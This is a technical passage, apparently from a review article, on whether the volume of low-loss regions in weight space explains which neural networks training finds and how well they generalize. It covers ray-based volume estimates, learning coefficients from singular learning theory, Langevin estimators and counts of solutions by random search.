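Fan and colleagues consider this result compatible with the volume hypothesis, which predicts that training on 60 images will find the kind of network with the largest volume. In these experiments it did. The better network also fits the 60 images, but its volume is so small that training on them alone never finds it. More data shrinks the volume of the poor networks until the better one has the largest.

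They also measured how the longest ray shrinks as the dataset grows, this time evaluating each network on its own training data. The ray's length fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples.

| Data and network | Accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Accuracy with all the data | Length of the longest ray after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 66% of its previous length |
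| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 58% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a tenfold increase in data lowers its estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The rate depends on the method. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 made the decline steeper for this network, and leaving out the scaling by filter size roughly halved the exponent.

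The pattern did not always hold on the swiss roll or on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, here 97). In these tasks, training on large enough datasets sometimes found networks with smaller volumes than those trained on even more data. Volumes varied as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes, and on the swiss roll the choice of threshold could change which network had the larger estimated volume. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may have more total volume than a few large ones in these tasks. This would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis, but measurements around single networks cannot test whether it is true.

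In a single training run on modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the training loss, but accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The volume shrank steadily throughout. The network had a smaller volume when it generalized than when it memorized, the opposite of the result in the poisoning experiments.

When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the training method, smaller batches and sharpness-aware training both led to larger volumes and better accuracy, which is the more familiar relationship. The relationship between volume and generalization therefore depends on what causes the volumes to differ.

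### A negative result on learning behaviour

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their estimator, later tested whether local volume could help predict what a network will learn. The group measured local volume in untrained networks with one to five additional layers, five kinds of activation function and a range of weight sizes, using 100 random seeds for each combination. Earlier work with other measures of complexity had found that deeper networks and larger weights produce more complex functions. If local volume measures simplicity, it should have been lower in deeper networks and those with larger weights, but it was not.

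EleutherAI then trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training, as in the earlier experiments, but the final volumes did not seem to correlate well with how the networks learned. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks generalized after memorizing the training data. A single number may not capture what an architecture learns easily, or the estimates may be too inaccurate to show a real relationship. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

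In a later update, EleutherAI reported that local volume was also not competitive at detecting misaligned models or unusual inputs, and said it did not plan further research in this direction.

### When comparisons survive a shared bias

Most conclusions in this literature depend on which of two volumes is larger, so an error that affects both equally would not matter. If one ellipsoid is an enlarged copy of another, a typical ray underestimates both volumes by the same factor, and the estimated ratio is correct. Fan and colleagues argue more generally that errors do not matter in practice when they are smaller than the differences in volume. Only the difference between the two biases affects the comparison, and it depends on the shapes of the regions.

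In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has the volume of about 10³⁰¹ unit balls, and a single ray from its center gives this volume exactly. An ellipsoid with radius 1 along 500 axes and radius 10 along the other 500 is 10¹⁹⁹ times larger than the ball, but the estimate from a typical ray is only about 10¹⁴⁸ unit balls. The ball therefore appears larger by 153 orders of magnitude, and almost every repetition would give a similar gap in the same wrong direction.

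A region's shape can also make ray estimates exaggerate a real difference in volume. If a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions is shrunk to a radius of 0.1 along 100 axes, its true volume falls by 100 orders of magnitude, but the estimate from a typical ray falls by 519. If poisoning adds a limited number of very sharp directions, poisoned networks do have smaller volumes, but the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude could be greatly inflated.

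Repeating the measurement with more rays is a weak check. Fan and colleagues found the same trends with 50 rays as with 500, so the results are stable. But in the ball and ellipsoid example, even a million rays would still rank the two volumes in the wrong order.

A fixed loss threshold can also bias comparisons. If the threshold is 0.1 and two networks start at losses of 0 and 0.02, the second network's loss can rise by only 0.08. With the same quadratic curvature, its radii are about 11 percent shorter. In a network with 235,000 weights, this alone makes its volume more than 11,000 orders of magnitude smaller. Measuring KL divergence from each network's own behaviour avoids this, because both networks then start at zero.

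Preconditioning is a better check on shape because it changes how much each direction contributes. It can also introduce bias if it suits one network better than the other, so Scherlis and Belrose always report the unpreconditioned estimate too. In their ConvNeXt comparison, the order was the same with and without preconditioning. Fan and colleagues varied the threshold, the number of rays, the architecture and the optimizer, but not the preconditioner. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are therefore strong evidence that networks trained on more data are more sensitive to random changes in their weights, but weaker evidence about the volumes.

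None of these checks accounts for parts of a region that lie behind a bend. Rays miss more of a more curved region, and drawing more rays or choosing their directions better does not fix this.

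## How volume shrinks with the loss threshold

A ray estimate gives the volume of a low-loss region at one threshold. How fast the volume shrinks as the threshold falls also depends on the region's shape. For the loss x², the points below a threshold ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so a threshold 10,000 times lower makes the interval 100 times shorter. For x⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and the same change makes it only 10 times shorter.

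Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, includes a general law for this shrinkage. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the law to the surroundings of a single minimum w*. As ε falls to zero, the volume of nearby points whose loss is within ε of the minimum approaches

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^Λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1).

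The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient. Most papers write it as λ, but the formulas above already use that letter for curvatures. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when m = 1 the logarithm drops out. The theory assumes the loss is analytic (very smooth) and applies to the population loss, the average over all the data the network could be given. Most volume measurements use the training loss instead.

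If the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in all n directions, Λ is n/2, because each half-width of the ellipsoid is proportional to √ε. A direction along which the loss never changes adds nothing to Λ, and a direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ adds ¼ instead of ½. Flatter regions therefore have a smaller Λ and lose volume more slowly as the threshold falls. When m = 1, halving a small threshold divides the volume by 2^Λ, so specifying a network to the new threshold takes Λ more bits. This lets us state Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat-minima idea without assuming that the region is a box or an ellipsoid.

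Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves Λ unchanged. The change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent. The rescaled copies of a ReLU unit on the curve vw = 1 all have Λ = ½, even though their Hessian traces range from 2 to infinity.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a local coefficient requires a choice of radius, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest one found anywhere in it. For the loss a²b⁴, the minimum at (0, 0.5) has a coefficient of ½ within a radius of 0.4 but ¼ within a radius of 0.6, because the larger disc also contains points where b = 0.

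### Two valleys that cross

Consider a single linear unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, trained on x = 1 with correct output 0. Its squared error is a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a plus sign whose arms get thinner towards the ends. Its area is

4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)),

so Λ = ½ and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² has Λ = 1 and an area of πε. The last column of the table gives the exponent that one would measure for the plus sign by changing the threshold slightly.

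| Threshold ε | Area of the plus sign | Area of the bowl | Measured exponent of the plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.031 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.224 | 0.00031 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.032 | 0.0000031 | 0.44 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0041 | 0.000000031 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 0.0001, the plus sign is about 700 times larger than the bowl. Because of the logarithm, the measured exponent approaches ½ so slowly that it comes within 0.01 of ½ only at a threshold of about 10⁻⁴³. Measurements at any practical threshold therefore underestimate the exponent.

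At the crossing, every entry of the Hessian is zero, so the ellipsoid formula gives an infinite region. Straight lines from the crossing reach the whole plus sign, which is star-shaped about that point. From an anchor on one of the arms, at (0.5, 0), straight lines reach an area of about 0.121 when ε = 0.0001, or 54 percent of the region. They cover nearly all of the anchor's own arm but extend only about 0.1 into each half of the other arm, where each half has length 1. Lowering the threshold ε to 10⁻⁸ reduces the share to 30 percent.

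In a region made of 100 such plus signs, one for each pair of weights, the shares for the pairs are multiplied together. At the 0.0001 threshold, straight lines from an anchor at (0.5, 0) in every pair would then reach less than one part in 10²⁶ of the volume.

### How the amount of data enters

In Bayesian statistics, a network's posterior probability density is proportional to its prior density times e^(−N·L), where N is the number of training examples and L is the average training loss. For a given prior density, raising L by 1/N divides the posterior density by e. The posterior therefore lies mostly in the region where the loss is within roughly 1/N of the minimum. The volume of this region is proportional to N^(−Λ) if m = 1.

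The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total prior density weighted by e^(−N·L), so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give Watanabe's formula for the region around a minimum w*:

F = N·L(w*) + Λ·log N − (m − 1)·log log N + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

If two minima have equal loss, the posterior eventually favours the one with the smaller coefficient. For example, if their coefficients are 10 and 15, the ratio of the first minimum's probability to the second's grows as N⁵.

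A better fit can outweigh a smaller coefficient. Suppose solution A has a coefficient of 10 and solution B has a coefficient of 15, but B's loss is lower by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 10 units to its free energy relative to B's, while its smaller coefficient subtracts 5·log(10,000) ≈ 46, so the posterior favours A. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 and the smaller coefficient subtracts 58, so the posterior favours B. The preference switches at about 54,500 examples.

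These calculations leave out the constant c, which can matter. If A and B have equal loss but B's constant is 10²⁰ times larger, B remains ahead until N reaches 10,000. In networks with many weights, modest differences in width can make this ratio far larger. The local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimate includes the constant and the learning coefficient does not, so neither can replace the other at a realistic amount of data.

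The formula applies to Bayesian posteriors, and we don't yet know whether gradient descent favours the same solutions. Wang and Murfet describe the link as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Even in a simple quadratic valley, exact sampling requires equally strong noise in all directions, but SGD noise is stronger in steeper directions.

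Wang and Murfet tested the hypothesis indirectly with small transformers that classify sequences of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks whether there are equally many opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, changed the weight of those examples, and retrained the models. The share of models that learned each algorithm shifted. However, the most influential sequences were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Giving such sequences more weight might steer training for other reasons too, so the experiment is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of the coefficient.

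### Estimating the coefficient by random motion

Nobody can measure the volume of a large network's low-loss region at ever lower thresholds, so Lau and colleagues use an average loss instead. Suppose V(ε) = c·ε^Λ and we draw networks near w* with probability proportional to e^(−tK), where K is the loss above the minimum. The average of K is then exactly Λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives the coefficient Λ. For example, if t = 1,000 and the average excess loss is 0.002, the coefficient is 2, the same as for a parabola with four weights.

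Lau and colleagues set t = N/log N and draw the networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the anchor w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and take a small step downhill.
3. Pull the weights back towards the anchor with a force proportional to their distance from it, like a spring.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
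5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early part of the path, and average the loss over the rest.
6. Subtract the anchor's loss and multiply by t.

With step size η, spring strength γ and a vector z of standard normal random numbers, one update is

w ← w − (η/2)·[t∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η·z.

This method does not assume the region is convex or star-shaped. A sampler that starts on one arm of the plus sign can move through the crossing into the other arm, which straight lines from the same anchor mostly miss. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found lower coefficients and higher test accuracy with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum.

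The method also assumes that the sampler stays near the anchor. A spring holds it there, but the spring's strength γ affects the estimate. For the loss x², the estimate is t/(2t + γ), which is close to the correct value of ½ when γ is small but falls to ¼ when γ = 2t. If the spring is too weak, the sampler can drift into other basins.

The step size matters because the formula for the average loss holds only for infinitely small steps. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that for x² one typical step size raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.526, and doubling the step raises it to 0.556. Rescaling affects which step sizes work, although it leaves the true coefficient unchanged. On the curve vw = 1, the curvature at (100, 0.01) is 5,000 times that at (1, 1), so a step that works at (1, 1) can make the sampler diverge at (100,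 0.01).

The sampler also has to run long enough to reach equilibrium, where it visits each part of the region in the right proportion. It starts at the lowest point, so stopping too soon usually makes the estimate too low.

Finally, the anchor should be a minimum. Cai applied the estimator to five small networks during training on MNIST. After one pass through the data, its output averaged −3,161, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. The networks were still on a slope, so the sampler moved to points with lower loss than the anchor. Such values describe how the loss responds to noise at a certain scale and are not estimates of Λ.

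### Checks against known coefficients

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks only multiply matrices, and mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients. However, the test used the lowest coefficient among each network's solutions, and a randomly chosen solution may have a higher one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, improved the test by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. They used the most degenerate solutions for networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and typical, less degenerate solutions for networks with up to about 10,000 weights. They compared standard SGLD with four other samplers, two of which adapt the step size for each weight, as the RMSProp and Adam optimizers do.

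Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for ordinary SGLD, a large share of the runs diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the coefficients of different networks correctly. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at the typical solutions. A comparison between two networks can therefore be misleading if one is much more degenerate than the other.

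Errors are also hard to notice when the true answer is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that, on a small language model, SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign. The RMSProp version fails conspicuously when the step is too large, which they consider an advantage.

These samplers have no theoretical guarantee of convergence. Existing proofs usually require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with k layers is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its gradient can grow faster than that. For example, on the loss x⁴, the update x ← x − 0.01x³ moves from 10 to 0, but from 20 it moves to −60 and then to 2,100. The spring makes such large excursions unlikely but doesn't rule them out, so the good results of local sampling still lack a theoretical explanation.

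Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient for any polynomial loss with two weights (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*). They tested SGLD on small networks that use squaring as the activation function and the same two weights in every layer.

| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
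|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates are in the right order but all too low, and the error grows as the minimum becomes more degenerate. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings for every network and note that the estimator is sensitive to them. Runs that were too short may explain part of the error. With a step size of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, random noise alone moves each weight by about 0.3, while the spring would allow it to move about 1.

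Cai tested the estimator on the plus sign. With t = 10,000, a weak spring and an anchor close to the crossing, even perfect sampling would give about 0.43 instead of ½, because the logarithmic correction fades slowly as t grows. Cai's main concern is the noise from measuring the loss on small batches, which especially harms a variant that uses the variance of the loss instead of its average. The variance of K is Λ/t², so multiplying it by t² also gives Λ, without requiring the loss at the minimum. But multiplying by t² also magnifies the batch noise, and in the plus-sign experiment the uncorrected variance estimate was 6.68.

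Measuring the loss several times at the same weights shows how much of the variation is noise. Subtracting the noise brought the estimate to 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across trials. On MNIST, noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the uncorrected estimate after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected one rose. A change in noise can therefore make the uncorrected estimate fall during training, although Cai observed this in only one type of network and the result varied somewhat with the strength of the spring.

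Upper bounds offer another check. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives them for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations such as swish, including at points where solution sets cross. Suppose a network has one input, one output and h hidden units, and therefore 2h weights, and the correct output is always zero. At the point where all weights are zero, the bound on 2Λ is the number of terms of a certain sequence that can be added, in order, without the total exceeding h. For swish, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on.

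With three units, the budget covers the first two items, so Λ is at most 1, compared with n/2 = 3. With ten units, it covers three items and half of the fourth, so Λ is at most 1.75, compared with n/2 = 10. Spare units therefore raise the coefficient far less than they raise n/2. With one input, the bounds match the coefficients found in earlier work, but with two or more inputs they can be too high.

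### Why ray estimates look fully quadratic

In all these results, the learning coefficient is below n/2, often far below. But Scherlis and Belrose's ray estimates of volume for Pythia and ConvNeXt shrank as ε^(n/2), as if the loss curved upwards in every direction. They suggest that KL divergence or the Gaussian weighting is the cause.

KL divergence could make a region less degenerate, because it is a stricter condition than low loss. But a change to the weights that leaves every prediction the same does not change the KL divergence either. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, on texts totaling 10,926 tokens. At least three-quarters of the vocabulary never appeared in those texts, so the input weights for those tokens had no effect on the measurement, and the true exponent must be below n/2.

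The Gaussian distribution does not explain the gap either, because it gives a flat direction the same finite width at every threshold, and that direction still adds nothing to the exponent. Scherlis and Belrose propose testing this explanation by dropping the Gaussian weighting and adding a quadratic term to the cost. A term of fixed strength would curve every flat direction and make the exponent n/2 whether or not the original region was degenerate, so that result could not show whether the explanation is right.

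Degeneracy could also go undetected if the threshold is too large. Suppose the loss is x² when y is within 0.01 of zero, and increases by the square of any distance beyond that. At a threshold of 0.01, the region is much wider than the flat stretch and looks nearly round, with a measured exponent of 0.94. At 10⁻⁸, it is a thin strip with an exponent of 0.50. But for ConvNeXt, the exponent stayed at n/2 down to a threshold of 0.00001 nats, and an exactly flat direction would be detectable even at a larger threshold.

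The ray sampling is the most likely explanation. A small sample of rays can give an exponent of n/2 even if the region is not quadratic in every direction (see the previous section).

Testing the ray method on a deep linear network with a known coefficient could distinguish between these explanations. At an exact solution of the network's regression task, the KL divergence from the anchor is proportional to the excess population loss, so both have the same coefficient. If sampling along rays gave n/2 for such a network, the error would come from the sampling method. Running the Langevin estimator on Pythia with KL in place of the loss would then show how much that substitution matters.

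The low Langevin estimates also warrant some caution. For the CIFAR-10 network with 269,722 weights from the first section, t = N/log N is about 4,600 and n/2 is about 135,000. An estimate of n/2 would require an average excess loss of 29, but random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. As long as the sampled networks do no worse than guessing, the estimate cannot exceed about 10,600, or 8 percent of n/2. A value far below n/2 can therefore reflect the scale of the noise as well as exact degeneracy at the minimum. The theory also describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, whereas this network has more weights than training examples.

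### Grokking as a move between basins

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the coefficient to explain grokking, or delayed generalization. They propose that training starts in a memorizing basin with a high coefficient and later moves to a generalizing basin with a lower one. Both basins fit the training data, but with enough data the posterior favours the generalizing basin.

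They study modular addition with networks that have one hidden layer and squaring activations. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit has 3p weights, and rescaling removes one effective dimension per unit. A typical solution with K units therefore has a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2, provided K is not too large. With p = 97 and 100 units, this is 14,500, just below n/2 = 14,550. The coefficient is much lower if the solution uses fewer distinct units. With 20, the formula gives 2,900, although it holds only under certain conditions on how the units are arranged.

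The free energy formula can rank the two basins, but it can't predict when a network will move from one to the other, because the number of examples stays fixed during training. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question about optimization. In their experiments, coefficients estimated from the training data tracked the onset of generalization and varied with the severity of grokking. This correlation fits their account but doesn't show that the lower coefficient caused the move. They also penalized large weights during training, which could by itself push a network out of a memorizing solution. Also, the anchor may not be a minimum when the coefficient is estimated during the transition.

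The account seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that the volume around a network kept shrinking while it learned to generalize on modular arithmetic. Both can be right, because a region with a lower coefficient is only certain to be larger at low enough thresholds. Suppose that at loss threshold ε the memorizing basin has volume ε² and the generalizing one has volume 0.001·ε. The memorizing basin is then ten times larger at a threshold of 0.01, the two are equal at 0.001, and the generalizing basin is ten times larger at 0.0001.

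## Whether volume predicts which networks training finds

Rays, Hessians and Langevin sampling all start from a single trained network. The volume hypothesis is about every network that fits the training data, so a direct test has to sample the whole parameter space. The hypothesis also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other:

- Most of the volume of fitting networks generalizes well.
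- Training finds networks roughly in proportion to their volume.

If both are true, a random network that happens to fit the training data should do about as well on new data as a trained one.

### Guess-and-check

The most direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly until the network gets every training example right. Chiang and colleagues call this guess-and-check. It assumes nothing about the shape of the low-loss region. In tasks with very few training examples, they found that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, as did Pattern Search, which adjusts weights without computing gradients.

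The method works only on tiny datasets because it relies on guessing. Answers chosen at random from two classes fit N examples with probability 1/2ᴺ, or one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. With ten classes, the probability is one in 10³⁰ for just 30 examples. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) therefore uses only two classes at a time, with at most 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10.

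Peleg and Hein traced the earlier result to the way Chiang and colleagues had started SGD, with each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. The standard Kaiming initialization avoids this by scaling each layer's starting weights. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks per method, all fitted to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

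| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

Scaling does not affect guess-and-check, because it leaves every classification unchanged. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, but more training almost always improved their test accuracy. Networks that generalize as well as the trained ones therefore take up only a small part of the volume that fits the training data, at least with so few training examples.

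The two groups also disagree about the effect of width. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses after dividing each network's outputs by the product of its layers' weight norms. But this norm depends on how many directions a layer uses. A layer that passes on 100 directions unchanged has a norm of 10, although it stretches no input. Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by the fastest rate of change with respect to the input that they found on the training and test images. At a fixed normalized loss, wider random networks did better under the first normalization and worse under the second.

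Plain test accuracy does not require this choice. As width increased, random networks' test accuracy and chance of fitting the data hardly changed, while the accuracy of SGD-trained networks rose. Deeper random networks fitted the data less often and generalized worse, and SGD-trained networks also generalized worse or stayed the same with depth. In these tasks, volume gave some indication of how depth affects training but not of the benefit of width.

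### Counting networks with a reweighted random walk

Larger datasets require a method that searches for rare networks instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Counting is simplest when each weight can only be 1 or −1, so that n weights give 2ⁿ networks, but there are usually still too many to check one by one. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that checking every network with just 100 weights would take more than 10¹³ years at one network per nanosecond.

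Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks that classify A training images and Q test images correctly:

1. Set the estimate g to 1 for every combination of A and Q, and set a visit counter for each combination to zero.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
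4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to its visit counter.
5. Once every combination has had nearly equal numbers of visits, reset the counters and replace f by its square root.
6. Repeat from step 2 until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose a million networks reach one accuracy level and only one reaches another. An ordinary random walk would spend a million times as long at the first level. With correct estimates of these counts, the algorithm always accepts a move to the rare level but accepts a move back only once in a million tries, so it visits both levels equally often. The counts don't have to be known in advance. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that level too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

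Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. The longest runs took 645 hours, with 969 million steps per walk. To save time, they considered only networks that made at most five errors on the training set and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the peak.

This method can count solutions behind a bend, which rays miss, but only if the walk reaches them. The walk flipped only three to nine weights at a time and rejected any network with more than five training errors, so it could miss a group of solutions connected to the rest only through networks above that limit. Exchanging networks between walks reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since all the walks had the same error limit.

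### Results for 30, 300 and 600 examples

The experiments used all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The base and deeper networks have about 76,000 binary weights, and the wider one has about 152,000. Each cell of the table gives three test accuracies in percent: the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, the average for gradient descent on the full dataset, and the average for SGD.

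| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
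| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The count falls steeply on both sides of its peak, so a random network that fits the data almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak. For the base network on MNIST, the accuracy gap between this typical network and one trained by gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. Across both training methods, the gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it narrowed in eight and widened in four, but the widening was smaller than the spread among trained networks.

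Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. Part of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because differences between accuracies get smaller as both approach 100 percent. Measured as a ratio of error rates, the advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. At 600 examples, trained networks were still 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate in every comparison, and the experiments do not show whether the gap eventually closes.

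### Continuous weights and the data-size explanation

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a result more favourable to the volume hypothesis. They estimated entropy, the logarithm of volume, for each combination of training loss and performance on new data in four machine-learning tasks. Their method combines the Wang–Landau idea with molecular dynamics, a way of simulating moving atoms. The weights take the place of the atoms' positions, and gradients steer their motion, so the method works with continuous weights. At low training loss, networks from the largest part of the volume generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. In the journal version (2026), they describe this advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one task it disappears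 when the network is wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein to dataset size. They place the work of Yang and colleagues in the "high sample regime". In their view, typical solutions approach the performance of trained networks only with enough examples.

An earlier experiment by one of the same researchers does not fit this account well. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used 40 points from two spiral arms and networks with fewer than 300 weights. He compared the average test accuracy over the volume at a given training loss with the accuracy of networks trained to the same loss. The volume average was 83 to 87 percent, while the trained networks reached 71 to 78 percent. Typical solutions therefore did better than trained ones with only 40 examples, not many more than the 32 in Peleg and Hein's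 largest tests. The number of examples alone may not explain the disagreement.

These results support the claim that most of the low-loss volume contains networks that generalize well. They count against the claim that training finds networks in proportion to volume, because the trained networks generalized worse than typical low-loss networks. Zhang describes the trained networks as out of equilibrium. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* extends this idea to grokking. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, with the network stuck in a solution that does not generalize. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, however, trained networks generalized better than typical low-loss networks.

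The spiral comparison may have put the trained networks at a disadvantage. Their accuracy was still rising after 2,000 passes through the data, and was 2 to 4 points higher when training lasted 5,000. Zhang also restricted the volume calculation to weights within a fixed range, but describes no such limit for training. A classifier can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights. Within a fixed range, it has to rely more on separating the classes by a wide margin, which Peleg and Hein found to be associated with better test accuracy.

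The experiments also disagree about how the shape of a network affects its typical solutions.

| Experiment | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 40 spiral points | worse | better |
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | little change | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, 30 to 600 images | better in five of six cases | better in three of six |

A general rule about architecture and volume would have to explain all three rows. Pakman and colleagues think the differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

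### Solution density at fixed distances

Bae and Jeong kept the number of examples fixed at 512 and varied how the labels were arranged. They expressed the low-loss volume at each distance from a trained network as a local entropy. For a network with n weights, it is

φ(r) = (1/n) · log(average of e^(−100·L)),

where L is the loss including a penalty on large weights, and the average covers all directions at a distance of r√n. At r = 1, the typical change per weight is 1. A network whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's counts for only e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, as much. Because of the division by n, small differences in φ are large differences in volume. With the 2,461 weights of the MNIST networks, a drop of 0.01 in φ means a volume about 50 billion times smaller.

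In a two-dimensional task, Bae and Jeong arranged two labels either in large patches or in a fine mixture. Mixing the labels made the volume fall faster, as described earlier, and also lowered the accuracy of the surrounding networks. At r = 1, the networks that contributed most to the volume classified about 93 percent of training points correctly in the patchy datasets, but only 59.8 percent in the most mixed one. The difference was smaller for pairs of MNIST digits, where accuracy was 97.9 percent for telling 0 from 1 and 89.3 percent for telling 4 from 9.

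Dataset size is therefore not the only property of the data that affects how much volume solutions fill. But these accuracies are for the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the surrounding networks generalize, which means it doesn't test the volume hypothesis directly.

### Random weights favour simple functions

The function-space version of the hypothesis counts functions instead of regions. Many weight settings compute the same function. The probability that random weights compute a function f is its prior probability, P(f). A toy network with two ReLU units, like the one in the first section, shows how uneven this prior can be. If each of its four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, it has 81 possible weight settings.

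| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| 0 for every input | 29 |
| x for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones | 10 |
| x for every input | 2 |
| the absolute value of x | 2 |
| 2x for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones | 1 |

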